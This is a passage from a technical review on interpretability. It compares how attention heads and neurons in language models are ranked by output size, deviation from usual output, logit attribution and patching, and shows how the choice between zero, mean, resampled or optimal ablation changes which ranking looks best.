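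The score is then the contribution of the passage that contains the fact, minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the remaining text. In the worked example, a 12-token passage adds 4.7 to the answer's logit through one head. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3, or 0.23 for every 12 tokens, so the head's score is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. Without this adjustment, most of the head's apparent contribution would come from text unrelated to the fact.

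To test the ranking, the researchers replaced each selected head's query with its average, so that the head could no longer choose where to attend based on the current text. They used questions whose answers require understanding a passage instead of copying from it, and measured how closely the model's output matched the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 with all its heads intact. These are the results with 50 heads ablated:

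| How the 50 heads were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |
| Attention weight, with the same comparison between passages | 0.148 |
| Attention to copied words | 0.292 |

Ablating random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402.

The two scores in the second row differ only in whether they include r · W_O uⱼ, so comparing them shows the effect of using the output direction. Including it helped on three of six models and made little difference on two. On the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, it did worse at larger numbers of heads. Ablating 20 heads chosen by attention weight lowered the model's score to 0.118, while ablating 20 chosen by logit contribution left it at 0.369.

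Heads that add directly to the answer's logit might seem important only because removing them lowers that logit. To control for this, Gema and colleagues also ablated the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which make large contributions to the answer's logit too, but mostly from outside the relevant passage. Performance stayed close to normal, so a large contribution in a relevant direction was not enough to make a head important for this task.

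### Effects that pass through later layers

DLA can miss a head whose output matters mainly because later components use it. In Qwen2.5-3B, Bhardia and colleagues found that a head in layer 20 was the most important source of input to the two heads in layer 24 that help compare numbers. They used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another. A head like this could be essential to the answer even if it has almost no direct effect on "Yes" or "No".

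DLA can also overrate a head if later components erase its output. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) describes such a head in the first layer of GELU-4L, a small research model. After "I went to university at Michigan", the head appeared to help the model choose between "State" and "University". But its measured effect on that choice stayed the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head was not using the prompt to choose between the two words.

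Information flow routes pass through later layers, but they are based on the size and direction of each term in the stream, not its effect on the next component. An MLP block might respond strongly to a small term and not at all to a large one. The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't give a head a higher score for changing where later heads attend.

Combining shares with logits does not fully solve this problem. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) introduces ALTI-Logit, which uses proximity shares to trace attention heads' effects on a logit back to the input tokens. But Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the method stops tracing when it reaches an MLP block's output. If a neuron raises the correct logit because of information from an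 earlier head, the head gets no credit for that effect.

A tuned lens can correct for some of what later layers do. It is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that predicts the model's final output from the residual stream at that layer. When Gema and colleagues added a tuned lens to their score for Gemma-3-27B, two heads in layer 11 moved into the top group, but most of the top heads were still in later layers. A linear map cannot reproduce the nonlinear processing in MLP blocks, so the corrected score can still miss heads that act through those blocks.

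Activation patching does include these effects, and its top ten heads shared only two with the logit-contribution top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, several first-layer heads also ranked high by logit contribution but not by patching. Gema and colleagues could not tell whether later layers cancel these heads' effects or whether other heads compensate when only one is patched.

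## Subtracting a component's usual output before ranking

A component with a large output on the task's prompts may have an equally large output on any other text. In the fact-recall experiment by Dai and colleagues, the neurons with the highest activations were almost as active on random texts as on texts about the fact. The neurons chosen by integrated gradients were much less active on both, but their activation differed between the two kinds of text by about twice as much as that of the highest-activation neurons. Ranking components by how far their output differs from its usual value might therefore avoid one of the main failures of size rankings.

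### Components that are large on every input

The most extreme example is in the residual stream, where Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest of these massive activations is about 2,600, while the median size of all activations in the stream is 0.2. A short text has at most four massive activations, always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

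The values of massive activations barely depend on the text. Across 100 text samples, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69 to 37 per cent. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy stayed at 69 per cent, which shows that the model's performance depends on these large values but hardly on their variation.

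A massive activation is one coordinate of the residual stream, to which each head and neuron adds its output. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear within a single layer, so components in that layer must add very large vectors at those positions. A magnitude score that includes the first token will probably rank those components near the top on any text.

Subtracting the average removes most of this size. If c̄ is a component's average contribution over a set of texts, its average squared size on those texts has two parts:

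average of ‖c‖² = ‖c̄‖² + average of ‖c − c̄‖²

The first part is the same on every input, and the second is the variation between inputs. The same formula applies to a single coordinate. For the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B, the variation makes up only 0.3 per cent of the total.

However, a standard deviation of 141 is more than 200 times that of the ordinary coordinates Sun and colleagues measured (0.3 to 0.6), so a ranking by deviation could still put the massive activation first, even though its variation hardly affects the output. Normalisation probably explains the small effect. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalisation turns the stream at these tokens into nearly constant vectors before the attention heads read it. Dividing each deviation by its standard deviation, as standardised activation does for neurons, would correct for the difference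 in scale.

Some neurons also rank highly on a large share of texts. Shilov and colleagues found 17 of these always-on neurons in Llama-3.1-8B using activation times gradient, so multiplying by a gradient does not necessarily remove such neurons from the top of a ranking. They excluded all 17 from their communities and linked two neurons only if both made the top five on the same prompts much more often than their separate frequencies would predict. This corrects for how often a neuron ranks highly, not for how active it usually is. Standardising the activation did not help in their comparison of neuron scores.

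### Choosing a reference value

A deviation score is the length of the difference between a component's contribution and a reference value c′:

deviation = ‖c − c′‖

The reference value can be the component's average over ordinary text, its average over another class of inputs, or its output on a contrasting prompt. Suppose a researcher wants to find the heads that work out a task from examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:". The contrasting prompt has the same layout, but its answers are shuffled so that they no longer follow a rule. Three heads might have these outputs:

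| Head | Ordinary text | Task prompt | Shuffled prompt | Size on task prompt | Deviation from ordinary text | Deviation from shuffled prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 0) | (6, 1) | (6, 0) | 6.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| C | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.2 | 2 | 2 |

Head A ranks first by size because its output is always large. Head B ranks first by deviation from its output on ordinary text because it responds to the layout of the examples. Head C ranks first only when the shuffled prompt is the baseline, because that prompt keeps the layout and removes the rule. But like activation patching, this score misses any head whose output is the same on both prompts.

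When there are several task prompts, averaging the vectors before measuring their length leaves only the changes that are consistent across the task. Opposite changes cancel, as positive and negative attribution scores do when averaged.

### Function vectors

The most detailed test of deviation scores for heads comes from research on function vectors. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that a few heads carry a representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. The sum of these heads' average outputs is a function vector. Adding the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream while the model processes "good:" with no examples can make the model answer "bad".

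Todd and colleagues find the heads by activation patching. For each head, they first compute its average output ā at the last token of the task's prompts. They then run the model on a prompt with shuffled answers, replace the head's output with ā, and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes:

indirect effect = p(correct answer, with the head's output set to ā) − p(correct answer)

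A head's average indirect effect is its indirect effect averaged over shuffled prompts and tasks. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 448 heads, the function vector is the sum of the mean outputs ā of the ten heads with the largest average indirect effects.

The researchers tested the vectors on six tasks, using only questions the model could answer after seeing ten examples. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5 per cent correctly. Adding the function vector raised this to 57.5 per cent, compared with only 9.5 per cent when adding the average of the whole residual stream. In Llama 2-70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent.

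These heads also matter when the prompt does contain examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Across 12 models, ablating the function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating the induction heads did. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads while keeping the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads intact lowered accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads did.

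### Finding function-vector heads by deviation

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested whether a deviation score can find these heads without patching. Their task prompts end in a colon, so they compared each head's average output at that colon with its usual output at colons in ordinary text:

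r = average output at the final colon − usual output at a colon

They then ranked the heads by ‖r‖. For Gemma-2-2B, they estimated the usual output from averages over a large body of web text:

usual output at a colon ≈ Σₜ Pₜ vₜ

Pₜ is the head's average attention from a colon to tokens of type t, and vₜ is the vector the head typically copies from those tokens. For GPT-J, the usual output is the average of the head's actual outputs at 241 colons.

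To test the rankings, Adler and colleagues took the top ten heads, built a vector from them and added it to prompts without examples. They either summed the ten heads' vectors and added the total at one layer, as Todd and colleagues do, or added each head's vector separately in its own layer. These are the shares of questions that Gemma-2-2B answered correctly. All the vectors are built from r, so only the choice of heads differs:

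| Task | Heads in both top tens | Summed: heads chosen by indirect effect | Summed: heads chosen by deviation | Separate: heads chosen by indirect effect | Separate: heads chosen by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 2 | 82% | 76% | 86% | 79% |
| Country to capital | 2–3 | 91% | 1% | 88% | 19% |
| Past tense | 3 | 87% | 93% | 89% | 97% |
| Country to language | 2 | 40% | 37% | 32% | 60% |
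| Country to currency | 2–3 | 38% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| English to French | 2 | 10% | 26% | 24% | 71% |

Each figure comes from 120 answers, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Choosing heads by indirect effect worked far better than choosing them by deviation for capitals and currencies, but worse for French translation and, with separate vectors, for languages. Heads chosen by deviation alone worked for some tasks and almost completely failed for others.

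The heads with the largest indirect effects were mostly in layers 12 to 15, and the same head ranked first on all six tasks. The heads with the largest deviations were mostly in layers 6 to 9 and varied more between tasks. Because the reference value comes from ordinary text, some of these earlier heads may have ranked highly for responding to the list-like layout of the prompts, like head B in the example. Computing the reference value from shuffled prompts would test this.

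Adler and colleagues found the ranking by indirect effect noisier on tasks where the model could more easily guess the answer from shuffled prompts. The indirect effect measures how much a head raises the correct answer's probability on those prompts, so there is less room for improvement when that probability is already high. It averaged 0.35 for antonyms and 0.28 for currencies, but only 0.04 for translation.

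### Whether the subtraction helps

Adler and colleagues also ranked Gemma-2-2B's heads by the length of their average output, without subtracting the usual output. This ranking shared five or six of its top ten heads with the deviation ranking. On capitals, the heads it selected gave 0 per cent accuracy, however strongly the researchers scaled the vectors. They conclude that the selection works because the usual output is subtracted. The capitals result is weak support for this, because the heads from the deviation ranking gave only 1 per cent accuracy with a summed vector and about 20 per cent with separate ones.

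On GPT-J, the subtraction made little difference to the choice of heads. Rankings by size and by deviation agreed, and the heads with the largest deviations worked as well as those found by Todd and colleagues:

| Task | Heads shared with Todd and colleagues' ten | Accuracy with their heads | Accuracy with heads chosen by deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 7 | 85% | 85% |
| Country to capital | 5 | 76% | 77% |
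| Past tense | 4 | 100% | 97% |

Ten random heads gave at most 1 per cent accuracy, so the test separates good selections from bad ones. But on past tense, two sets that shared only four heads had nearly the same accuracy, so the test can show that a selection is good enough to transfer the task, but not that it contains the most important heads. The overlap understates the agreement between methods. Todd and colleagues chose their ten heads by averaging over about 40 tasks. When Adler and colleagues repeated the patching procedure on each of these three tasks alone, they recovered only seven or eight of the ten.

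Subtraction helped more clearly in building the vector than in choosing the heads. When Gemma-2-2B's heads were chosen by indirect effect, building the summed vector from r instead of the average output raised accuracy from 57 to 82 per cent on antonyms, from 47 to 87 per cent on past tense and from 7 to 38 per cent on currencies. When heads were chosen by deviation, using r lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average. The best results often came from choosing heads by patching and then subtracting their usual output.

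The main advantage of ranking by deviation is its speed. Computing the indirect effects of GPT-J's heads takes 448 patched forward passes for each shuffled prompt. For Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, Adler and colleagues used ten shuffled prompts per task, or 2,080 patched passes. Once the usual outputs are known, the deviation score takes one ordinary pass per task prompt. Estimating the usual outputs for Gemma-2-2B took a pass over about two million tokens of text, but the estimates can be reused for every task. Attribution patching, which uses gradients, would also avoid most of the patched passes, so the speed advantage over it would be much smaller.

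### Heads that behave as usual but are still needed

A component can be essential to a task without departing from its usual behaviour. Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads by how far their outputs on ordinary web text deviated from predictions. For each common token, they predicted a head's average output from its typical attention and the vectors it typically copies, then measured the angle between the predicted and actual averages. This version of the score ignores the output's length.

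The top 20 included three induction heads and five heads that copy names in the indirect object identification task. The heads that supply information to these eight ranked near the bottom. One group records which token came before each token, which an induction head needs to find what to copy. Another marks words that have already appeared, which helps the name-copying heads copy the right name. Both groups do the same thing at every position, so their average behaviour is easy to predict. A researcher who kept only the heads with high deviation would remove the first step of each process.

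The ranking also depends on the choice of text. Adler and colleagues label three of the 15 heads with the lowest deviation on ordinary text in Gemma-2-2B as core function-vector heads. Such heads may do something unusual only when a prompt contains examples of a task, so a ranking computed on ordinary text would miss them.

### Differences between class means

Another way to choose a reference value is to divide the inputs into classes, such as past-tense and present-tense verbs, and compare a component's average in one class with its average in the other. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used this method on multilingual BERT. What they call neurons are the 768 coordinates of a word's vector after a given layer, not MLP neurons. If q(z) is the average vector for words in class z, coordinate i has the score:

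scoreᵢ = Σ |qᵢ(z) − qᵢ(z′)|, summed over pairs of classes

Computing the score takes only averaging and sorting. Antverg and Belinkov compared it with two rankings that require training a classifier, or probe, to predict the class from the vector. One ranks coordinates by the size of their weights in a linear probe. The other repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves the predictions of a probe that assumes each coordinate follows a bell curve.

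They first tested how well a probe could predict the class from only the top-ranked coordinates. The mean-difference ranking usually did worse than the other two. They then tested whether the language model itself uses those coordinates. To do this, they moved the coordinates towards the average of a different class and checked whether the model's predicted word changed in the intended way, for example from "makes" to "made".

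In this second test, the mean-difference ranking did best in most cases and needed fewer coordinates. For grammatical gender in Spanish, changing the top 50 coordinates from the mean-difference ranking in layer 2 produced the intended change in 37 per cent of predictions. The linear probe's ranking reached 29 per cent with 50 coordinates, and the other probe's 25 per cent with 80. For English tense, the linear probe's ranking produced slightly more of the intended changes in all three layers tested, but needed 50 or 60 coordinates, compared with 30 for the mean-difference ranking. In a second multilingual model, XLM-R, the linear probe and mean-difference rankings were about equally good.

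The intervention favours the mean-difference ranking because it moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between class means, so it changes that ranking's top coordinates most. When Antverg and Belinkov set the coordinates to zero instead, they found no clear difference between the rankings. Zeroing the top 50 for Spanish gender caused errors in only 1 per cent of predictions, and none of those errors was the intended change. The mean-difference ranking also tended to pick coordinates that the model uses for other purposes, since changing them caused many unrelated errors.

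### Heads that work against the right answer

Even after subtracting a reference value, the size of a head's response has no sign, so two heads can respond equally strongly to a task while one supports the correct answer and the other opposes it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found both kinds among heads that respond to the examples in a prompt, and calls the supporting heads writers and the opposing heads cancellers.

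The experiments used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and the model had to label a fifth pair. One family of rules compared numbers, for example by labelling a pair A if its sum was greater than 7. The other family based the label on whether the sum was divisible by a certain number.

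Wang shortlisted heads partly by direct logit attribution, after subtracting each head's average attribution on prompts with shuffled labels. The resulting score combines a deviation with a target direction, so it keeps its sign. Wang then changed the rule behind the examples, tested each head's direct effect on the answer, and assigned the heads to the two groups. Wang then zeroed each group on 500 new prompts per task and model.

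In Pythia-410M on the comparison rules, zeroing the eight writers lowered the correct label's log-probability relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Zeroing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29, and zeroing both groups left it almost unchanged. A researcher who removed all 14 heads together might have concluded that they did nothing. Removing only the cancellers increased accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. It also increased accuracy by 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points in the other five combinations of model and task. Before any heads were removed, the models were only 55 to 61 per cent accurate at choosing between two labels.

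Todd and colleagues' indirect effect is signed, so a head that lowers the correct answer's probability would rank near the bottom. A deviation ranking could place these cancellers at the top along with writers, which raise that probability. A function vector built from both might be weaker than one built from writers alone. Adler and colleagues did not check whether this contributed to the failures on capitals and currencies.

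Wang also ranked heads by the absolute size of their ablation effect, which discards the sign in the same way. The kind of head this ranking favored depended on the task. On the comparison rules, the models' top-20 lists together included 9 of the 14 cancellers but only 1 of the 27 writers. On the divisibility rules, they included 16 of the 27 writers and 1 of the 13 cancellers.

The sign of a head's effect on the correct answer can also change between tasks. In Pythia-410M, Wang found "cancellers", heads that worked against the right label on the comparison rules. Zeroing them on an antonym task lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so they were supporting the correct answer there.

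## How the choice of ablation changes which ranking looks best

The choice of reference value affects tests of a ranking as well as the ranking itself. Dai and colleagues and Yu and Ananiadou zeroed the neurons they selected, while Todd and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average from other prompts. These replacements change the residual stream by different amounts, so a component can look essential in one test and irrelevant in another. A size ranking may succeed or fail partly because of the test used.

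### How far each replacement moves the residual stream

Replacing a component's contribution c with another vector moves the residual stream by the distance between the two. That distance is ‖c‖ for zero ablation, ‖c − c̄‖ for mean ablation and ‖c − c′‖ for activation patching, where c̄ is the component's average contribution and c′ is its contribution on the other prompt. The magnitude score therefore equals the distance for zero ablation, and the deviation score equals the distance for mean ablation or patching, depending on which reference value it uses.

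Another common method, resampling, replaces the component's output with its output on a randomly chosen prompt. Let V be the average of ‖c − c̄‖², the variance of the component's contribution. Resampling moves the stream by an average squared distance of 2V, because the contributions on the two prompts vary independently. This is twice the average for mean ablation, so ranking components by average squared distance gives the same order under both methods.

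Suppose head A adds nearly the same vector on every prompt, with a length of 10 and a variation of only 0.1. Head B's output averages zero but typically has a length of 1. The last two columns give the square root of the average squared distance:

| Replacement | Average squared distance | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ‖c̄‖² + V | 10 | 1 |
| Mean | V | 0.1 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2V | 0.14 | 1.4 |

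Suppose the metric is linear, the gradient has length 1 and |cos θ| is 0.5 for every change. Zero ablation then changes the metric by 5 for head A and 0.5 for head B, while mean ablation changes it by 0.05 for A and 0.5 for B. Head A therefore looks ten times as important as B under zero ablation and a tenth as important under mean ablation.

Both results are correct. Zero ablation measures whether the model needs head A's output at all, and mean ablation measures whether it needs the part that changes from prompt to prompt. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies the heads of reasoning models, also splits a head's output into a constant part and a changing part.

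### Neurons with nearly constant activations

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports a real case that resembles head A. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each question, the researcher selected 12 neurons from two layers, using activation times gradient and the measured effect of zeroing each neuron.

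Zeroing the 12 selected neurons lowered the correct option's lead over the wrong one by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their averages from other capital questions changed the lead by less than 1 per cent, as did replacing them with the same neurons' activations from a single other question with the same correct letter.

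The activations barely differed between questions. Their median size was 2.53, while their median deviation from the average on other questions was 0.12. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so zeroing a typical one of these neurons moved the residual stream about 21 times as far as mean ablation did.

The neurons passed several other checks that might have suggested they stored facts about capitals. Their individual effects added up almost perfectly. Neurons chosen on the original questions also lowered the lead on ten new questions by 24 per cent. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even after the researcher swapped the two options.

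Using a gradient did not prevent this. Activation times gradient has a reference value of zero, so it can give a high score to a neuron with a constant activation if the answer depends on that constant.

The neurons could still be specific to the task. The researcher averaged their activations over other capital questions, so the ablation preserved anything common to all such questions. A neuron that signals "choose one of two options" would look unimportant in this test but might look important if the average came from ordinary text.

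A second experiment used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Here zeroing and resampling gave similar results. The experiment measured how much each method reduced the correct answer's lead over the intermediate answer, which is "Simba" in this example. In Qwen3-1.7B, the median drop was 1.31 times the original lead with zeroing and 1.37 times with resampling, which used values from another question. A drop larger than the original lead means that the model now scores the intermediate answer above the correct one. So the gap between ablation methods depends on the components and the task.

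### Matching the score to the test

A fair comparison between size and attribution should use the same reference value in both scores and in the test. Here g is the gradient:

| Test | Matching size-based score | Matching attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | ‖c‖ | g · c |
| Mean ablation | ‖c − c̄‖ | g · (c − c̄) |
| Activation patching | ‖c − c′‖ | g · (c − c′) |

The scores for mean ablation are a good match for resampling, because averaging g · (c − c″) over random prompts, where c″ is the output on each prompt, gives g · (c − c̄).

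Unlike attribution patching, the magnitude score ‖c‖ uses no gradient and measures activations from zero instead of from the patched-in value c′. If it does worse in a patching test, either difference could be the cause. Replacing ‖c‖ with ‖c − c′‖ gives both scores the same reference value, which isolates the effect of the gradient and takes only one extra forward pass.

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) study the same problem in image models. They rank pixels instead of components and use a deletion test, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the model's score for the image's class falls. They prove that, even in a linear model, the choice of replacement can change which ranking is best.

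In a linear model, the output is a sum of terms wᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is an input and wᵢ is its weight. Setting xᵢ to zero removes wᵢxᵢ, so activation times gradient gives the best ranking. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the output by wᵢ times the noise, so the best ranking uses the gradient alone.

Suppose one input has a value of 5 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 3. Zeroing them changes the output by 5 and 3, but adding noise with an average size of 0.5 to each changes it by 0.5 and 1.5 on average. Ranking by input size puts the first input on top, which matches the order under zeroing but not under noise.

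Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, using the image classifier ResNet50. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the original pixels. This is evidence about pixels, but tests on heads or neurons have the same weakness because they also have to replace the original value with another.

### Damage from unfamiliar states

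Zeroing a large output can also break a model by putting it in a state it never encountered in training. Normalisation is one possible cause. Suppose the residual stream is the sum of a constant contribution of length 10 and other contributions that are perpendicular to it and have a combined length of 5. The stream's length is √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2. Removing the constant contribution reduces the length to 5, so normalisation makes the rest about 2.2 times as large as usual. Later layers then receive enlarged versions of signals that the researcher did not intend to change.

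Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablating a component. They call the loss of the component's information "deletion" and damage caused by the replacement value "spoofing". Spoofing happens when the replacement value makes the model treat the input as a different one, or creates a combination of signals that did not occur in training.

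Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose a similar split and expect the second kind of damage to grow with the distance from a unit's usual value. They randomly chose half of the coordinates in the heads' outputs, measured before the output matrix W_O, and replaced them in several ways. The table shows how often each model's top prediction for the next token was correct:

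| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Value from random or generated text | 26–30% | 18–27% |

Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, probably because most of these coordinates have values centred on zero. Resampling was much more disruptive than either, so zero ablation is not always the most disruptive choice. The choice between zero and mean ablation should matter most for components with large constant outputs. These are a minority, so a random selection contains few of them, but a size ranking puts them at the top.

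Ranking components by activation size can look successful in a removal test without identifying the components specific to the task. If zeroing the top-ranked components ruins the model on all text, performance on the task collapses too. The massive activations found by Sun and colleagues are an extreme example. Setting them to zero destroyed the model's performance, but setting them to their averages did no harm.

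Zero ablation can also favour ranking by size when researchers keep the top components and remove the rest. Keeping head A from the earlier example and zeroing head B moves the stream by 1, while keeping B and zeroing A moves it by 10. With mean ablation, the distances are 1 and 0.1, so keeping B is better. A ranking by size uses some of the limited places on components with constant outputs, which mean ablation would have preserved anyway.

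A test that keeps only a few components changes most of the model, so it may be especially sensitive to the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares zero, mean and resampled values using components that its "lens" method identified for individual predictions. Removing those components gave results within seven percentage points of one another across the three replacements. Keeping only those components preserved 33 per cent of predictions with zeros but only 3 per cent with resampled values.

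The paper attributes the higher figure to components that oppose the prediction. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes them too, which can push the correct token's logit above its value in the full model. A circuit can therefore score well even if it leaves out much of how the model reached its answer.

Picard and colleagues found a related problem with insertion tests, which start from a fully replaced image and restore the highest-ranked pixels first. The order of attribution methods was more stable than in deletion tests, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike those in the training data. They suggest that methods score higher when they quickly return the model to familiar inputs. Restoring large components first might give a size ranking the same advantage in a circuit test, but neither study tested this.

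### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson proposed optimal ablation to reduce the damage from unfamiliar states. It replaces a component's output with the constant that least changes the model's predictions on a task:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss when the component's output is a

To find a*, the researchers start from the component's average output and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss, which compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it contains no information about the current prompt.

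No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. A random replacement draws a constant from some distribution, so its average loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any additional loss from zeros, means or resampled values to spoofing.

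They measured the effect of ablating each head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They then compared the results with those from patching in outputs from a prompt with different names:

| Replacement | Rank correlation with patching | Loss from optimal ablation as a share of this method's loss (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
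| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

Zero ablation's ranking agreed least with the ranking from patching. For a typical component, replacing the activation with a better constant than zero would have avoided about 89 per cent of the loss that zero ablation caused. Mean ablation and resampling agreed with patching almost equally well, which fits the derivation above, because their average squared distances differ only by a factor of two.

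A rough check using the losses shows that distance alone is a poor guide to the damage. If loss grew with the square of the distance in the same way on every prompt, resampling would cause twice as much loss as mean ablation, and the mean would be the optimal constant. The medians in the table suggest that resampling caused a little under twice as much loss as the mean, but the optimal constant caused only about a third as much as the mean, so the model must be more sensitive to some changes than to others.

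Patching also gives a low score to a component with a large but constant output, even if the model cannot work without that component, so these correlations do not make patching the correct standard for every purpose.

Optimal ablation is also hard to use for ranking circuits, because the best constants depend on which other components the researcher ablates. Finding new constants for every candidate circuit would take too much compute. The matching size-based score for optimal ablation would be ‖c − a*‖, but computing a* requires gradients, and the main advantage of size rankings is that they don't need them. Distance from the average output on the task's prompts is a substitute that takes less compute.

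### Experiments where the choice mattered less

Zero and mean ablation can also lead to similar conclusions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used zero ablation to find five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mean ablation of those heads caused 89 per cent as much damage as zero ablation on GSM8K and 92 per cent as much on arithmetic. Neither ablation had much effect on general tasks. These heads evidently do more than supply a constant that the model depends on.

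*Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested them on factual recall. The first layer's MLP ranked highest whether the researchers zeroed each group's output, set it to its average or replaced it with the output from another prompt, though the sizes of the effects differed. Agreement on the top group is weak evidence about individual neurons, because different neurons within the MLP could matter under each method.

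In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the choice of replacement values changed how accurately a ranking identified backup heads, but not which method scored highest. Backup heads are the heads in GPT-2 small that take over when the main heads for indirect object identification stop working. The paper measures accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with means. The paper's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across all the replacements tested.

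In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) compared mean ablation with patching. They trained small transformers to predict the next step of proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. For each of nine tasks, they chose the ten heads with the most connections in the extracted circuits, then counted how many were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects. Random selection would give a total of about nine out of 90. In an ordinary model, the total was 31 with mean ablation and 32 with patching. In a model with 75 per cent of its weights set to zero, it was 46 with mean ablation and 39 with patching.

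The two interventions could have identified different heads even though their totals are similar. Sheng and Fu did not include zero ablation, for which the derivation predicts the largest difference.

Their main results concern other choices that can change a ranking. When they compared the top ten heads in the two models, the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads averaged 0.67 on successful predictions. But many heads had tied scores, and the software broke ties by the order it listed them in. Breaking ties at random reduced the figure to 0.03. Magnitude scores rarely tie, so this problem is more likely to affect scores based on counts, such as how often a neuron is active.

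In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits for six tasks in five models. They ranked components by attribution scores that used a contrasting prompt as the reference value, but tested the circuits mainly by zero ablation. This mismatch could matter because a component with the same large output on both prompts scores zero, yet zeroing it may damage the model. Their conclusions still held when they repeated the experiments with mean ablation.

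*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation, despite its side effects, because mean ablation often showed little difference between groups of heads. The paper treats a large effect as evidence that the model depends on the heads' complete output, not as an exact measure of their role. Mean ablation may have shown smaller differences because it changes the heads' output less. If zeroing separated the groups mainly by removing output that stays the same across inputs, the clearer result would be weak evidence of what the heads contribute to a particular answer.

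### Size can lose even under zero ablation

Zero ablation does not always favour ranking by size. Shilov and colleagues used it in all three of their neuron tests, and their weighted activation score, |m|·‖v‖, is exactly the distance that zeroing a neuron moves the residual stream. Yet that score explained less than a third as many prompts as activation times gradient. Both scores use zero as their reference value, as the ablation does, so a mismatch with the test cannot account for the gap.

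However, they corrected for how often each neuron ranks highly, which partly offset the advantage that zero ablation gives to activation size. A neuron in the top five on every prompt cannot appear with another neuron more often than expected, so it gets no links in their search for communities. Neurons with large constant activations would therefore rarely join a community, even if zeroing them would severely damage the model.

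Yu and Ananiadou's experiment had no such filter, yet zeroing the neurons with the largest contributions did not lower the correct answer's average probability. Zeroing them changed the residual stream a lot, but mostly not in a direction that made the correct answer less likely.

The effect on head rankings is less certain. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed heads with small outputs, so output norm was the matching score for their test. With mean ablation, a head with a large but nearly constant output might be just as easy to remove, since a fixed vector could replace it. Only the deviation score would identify such heads. None of these studies ranked the same heads by both scores and compared the rankings under zero and mean ablation.

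## What a strong simple baseline says about a benchmark

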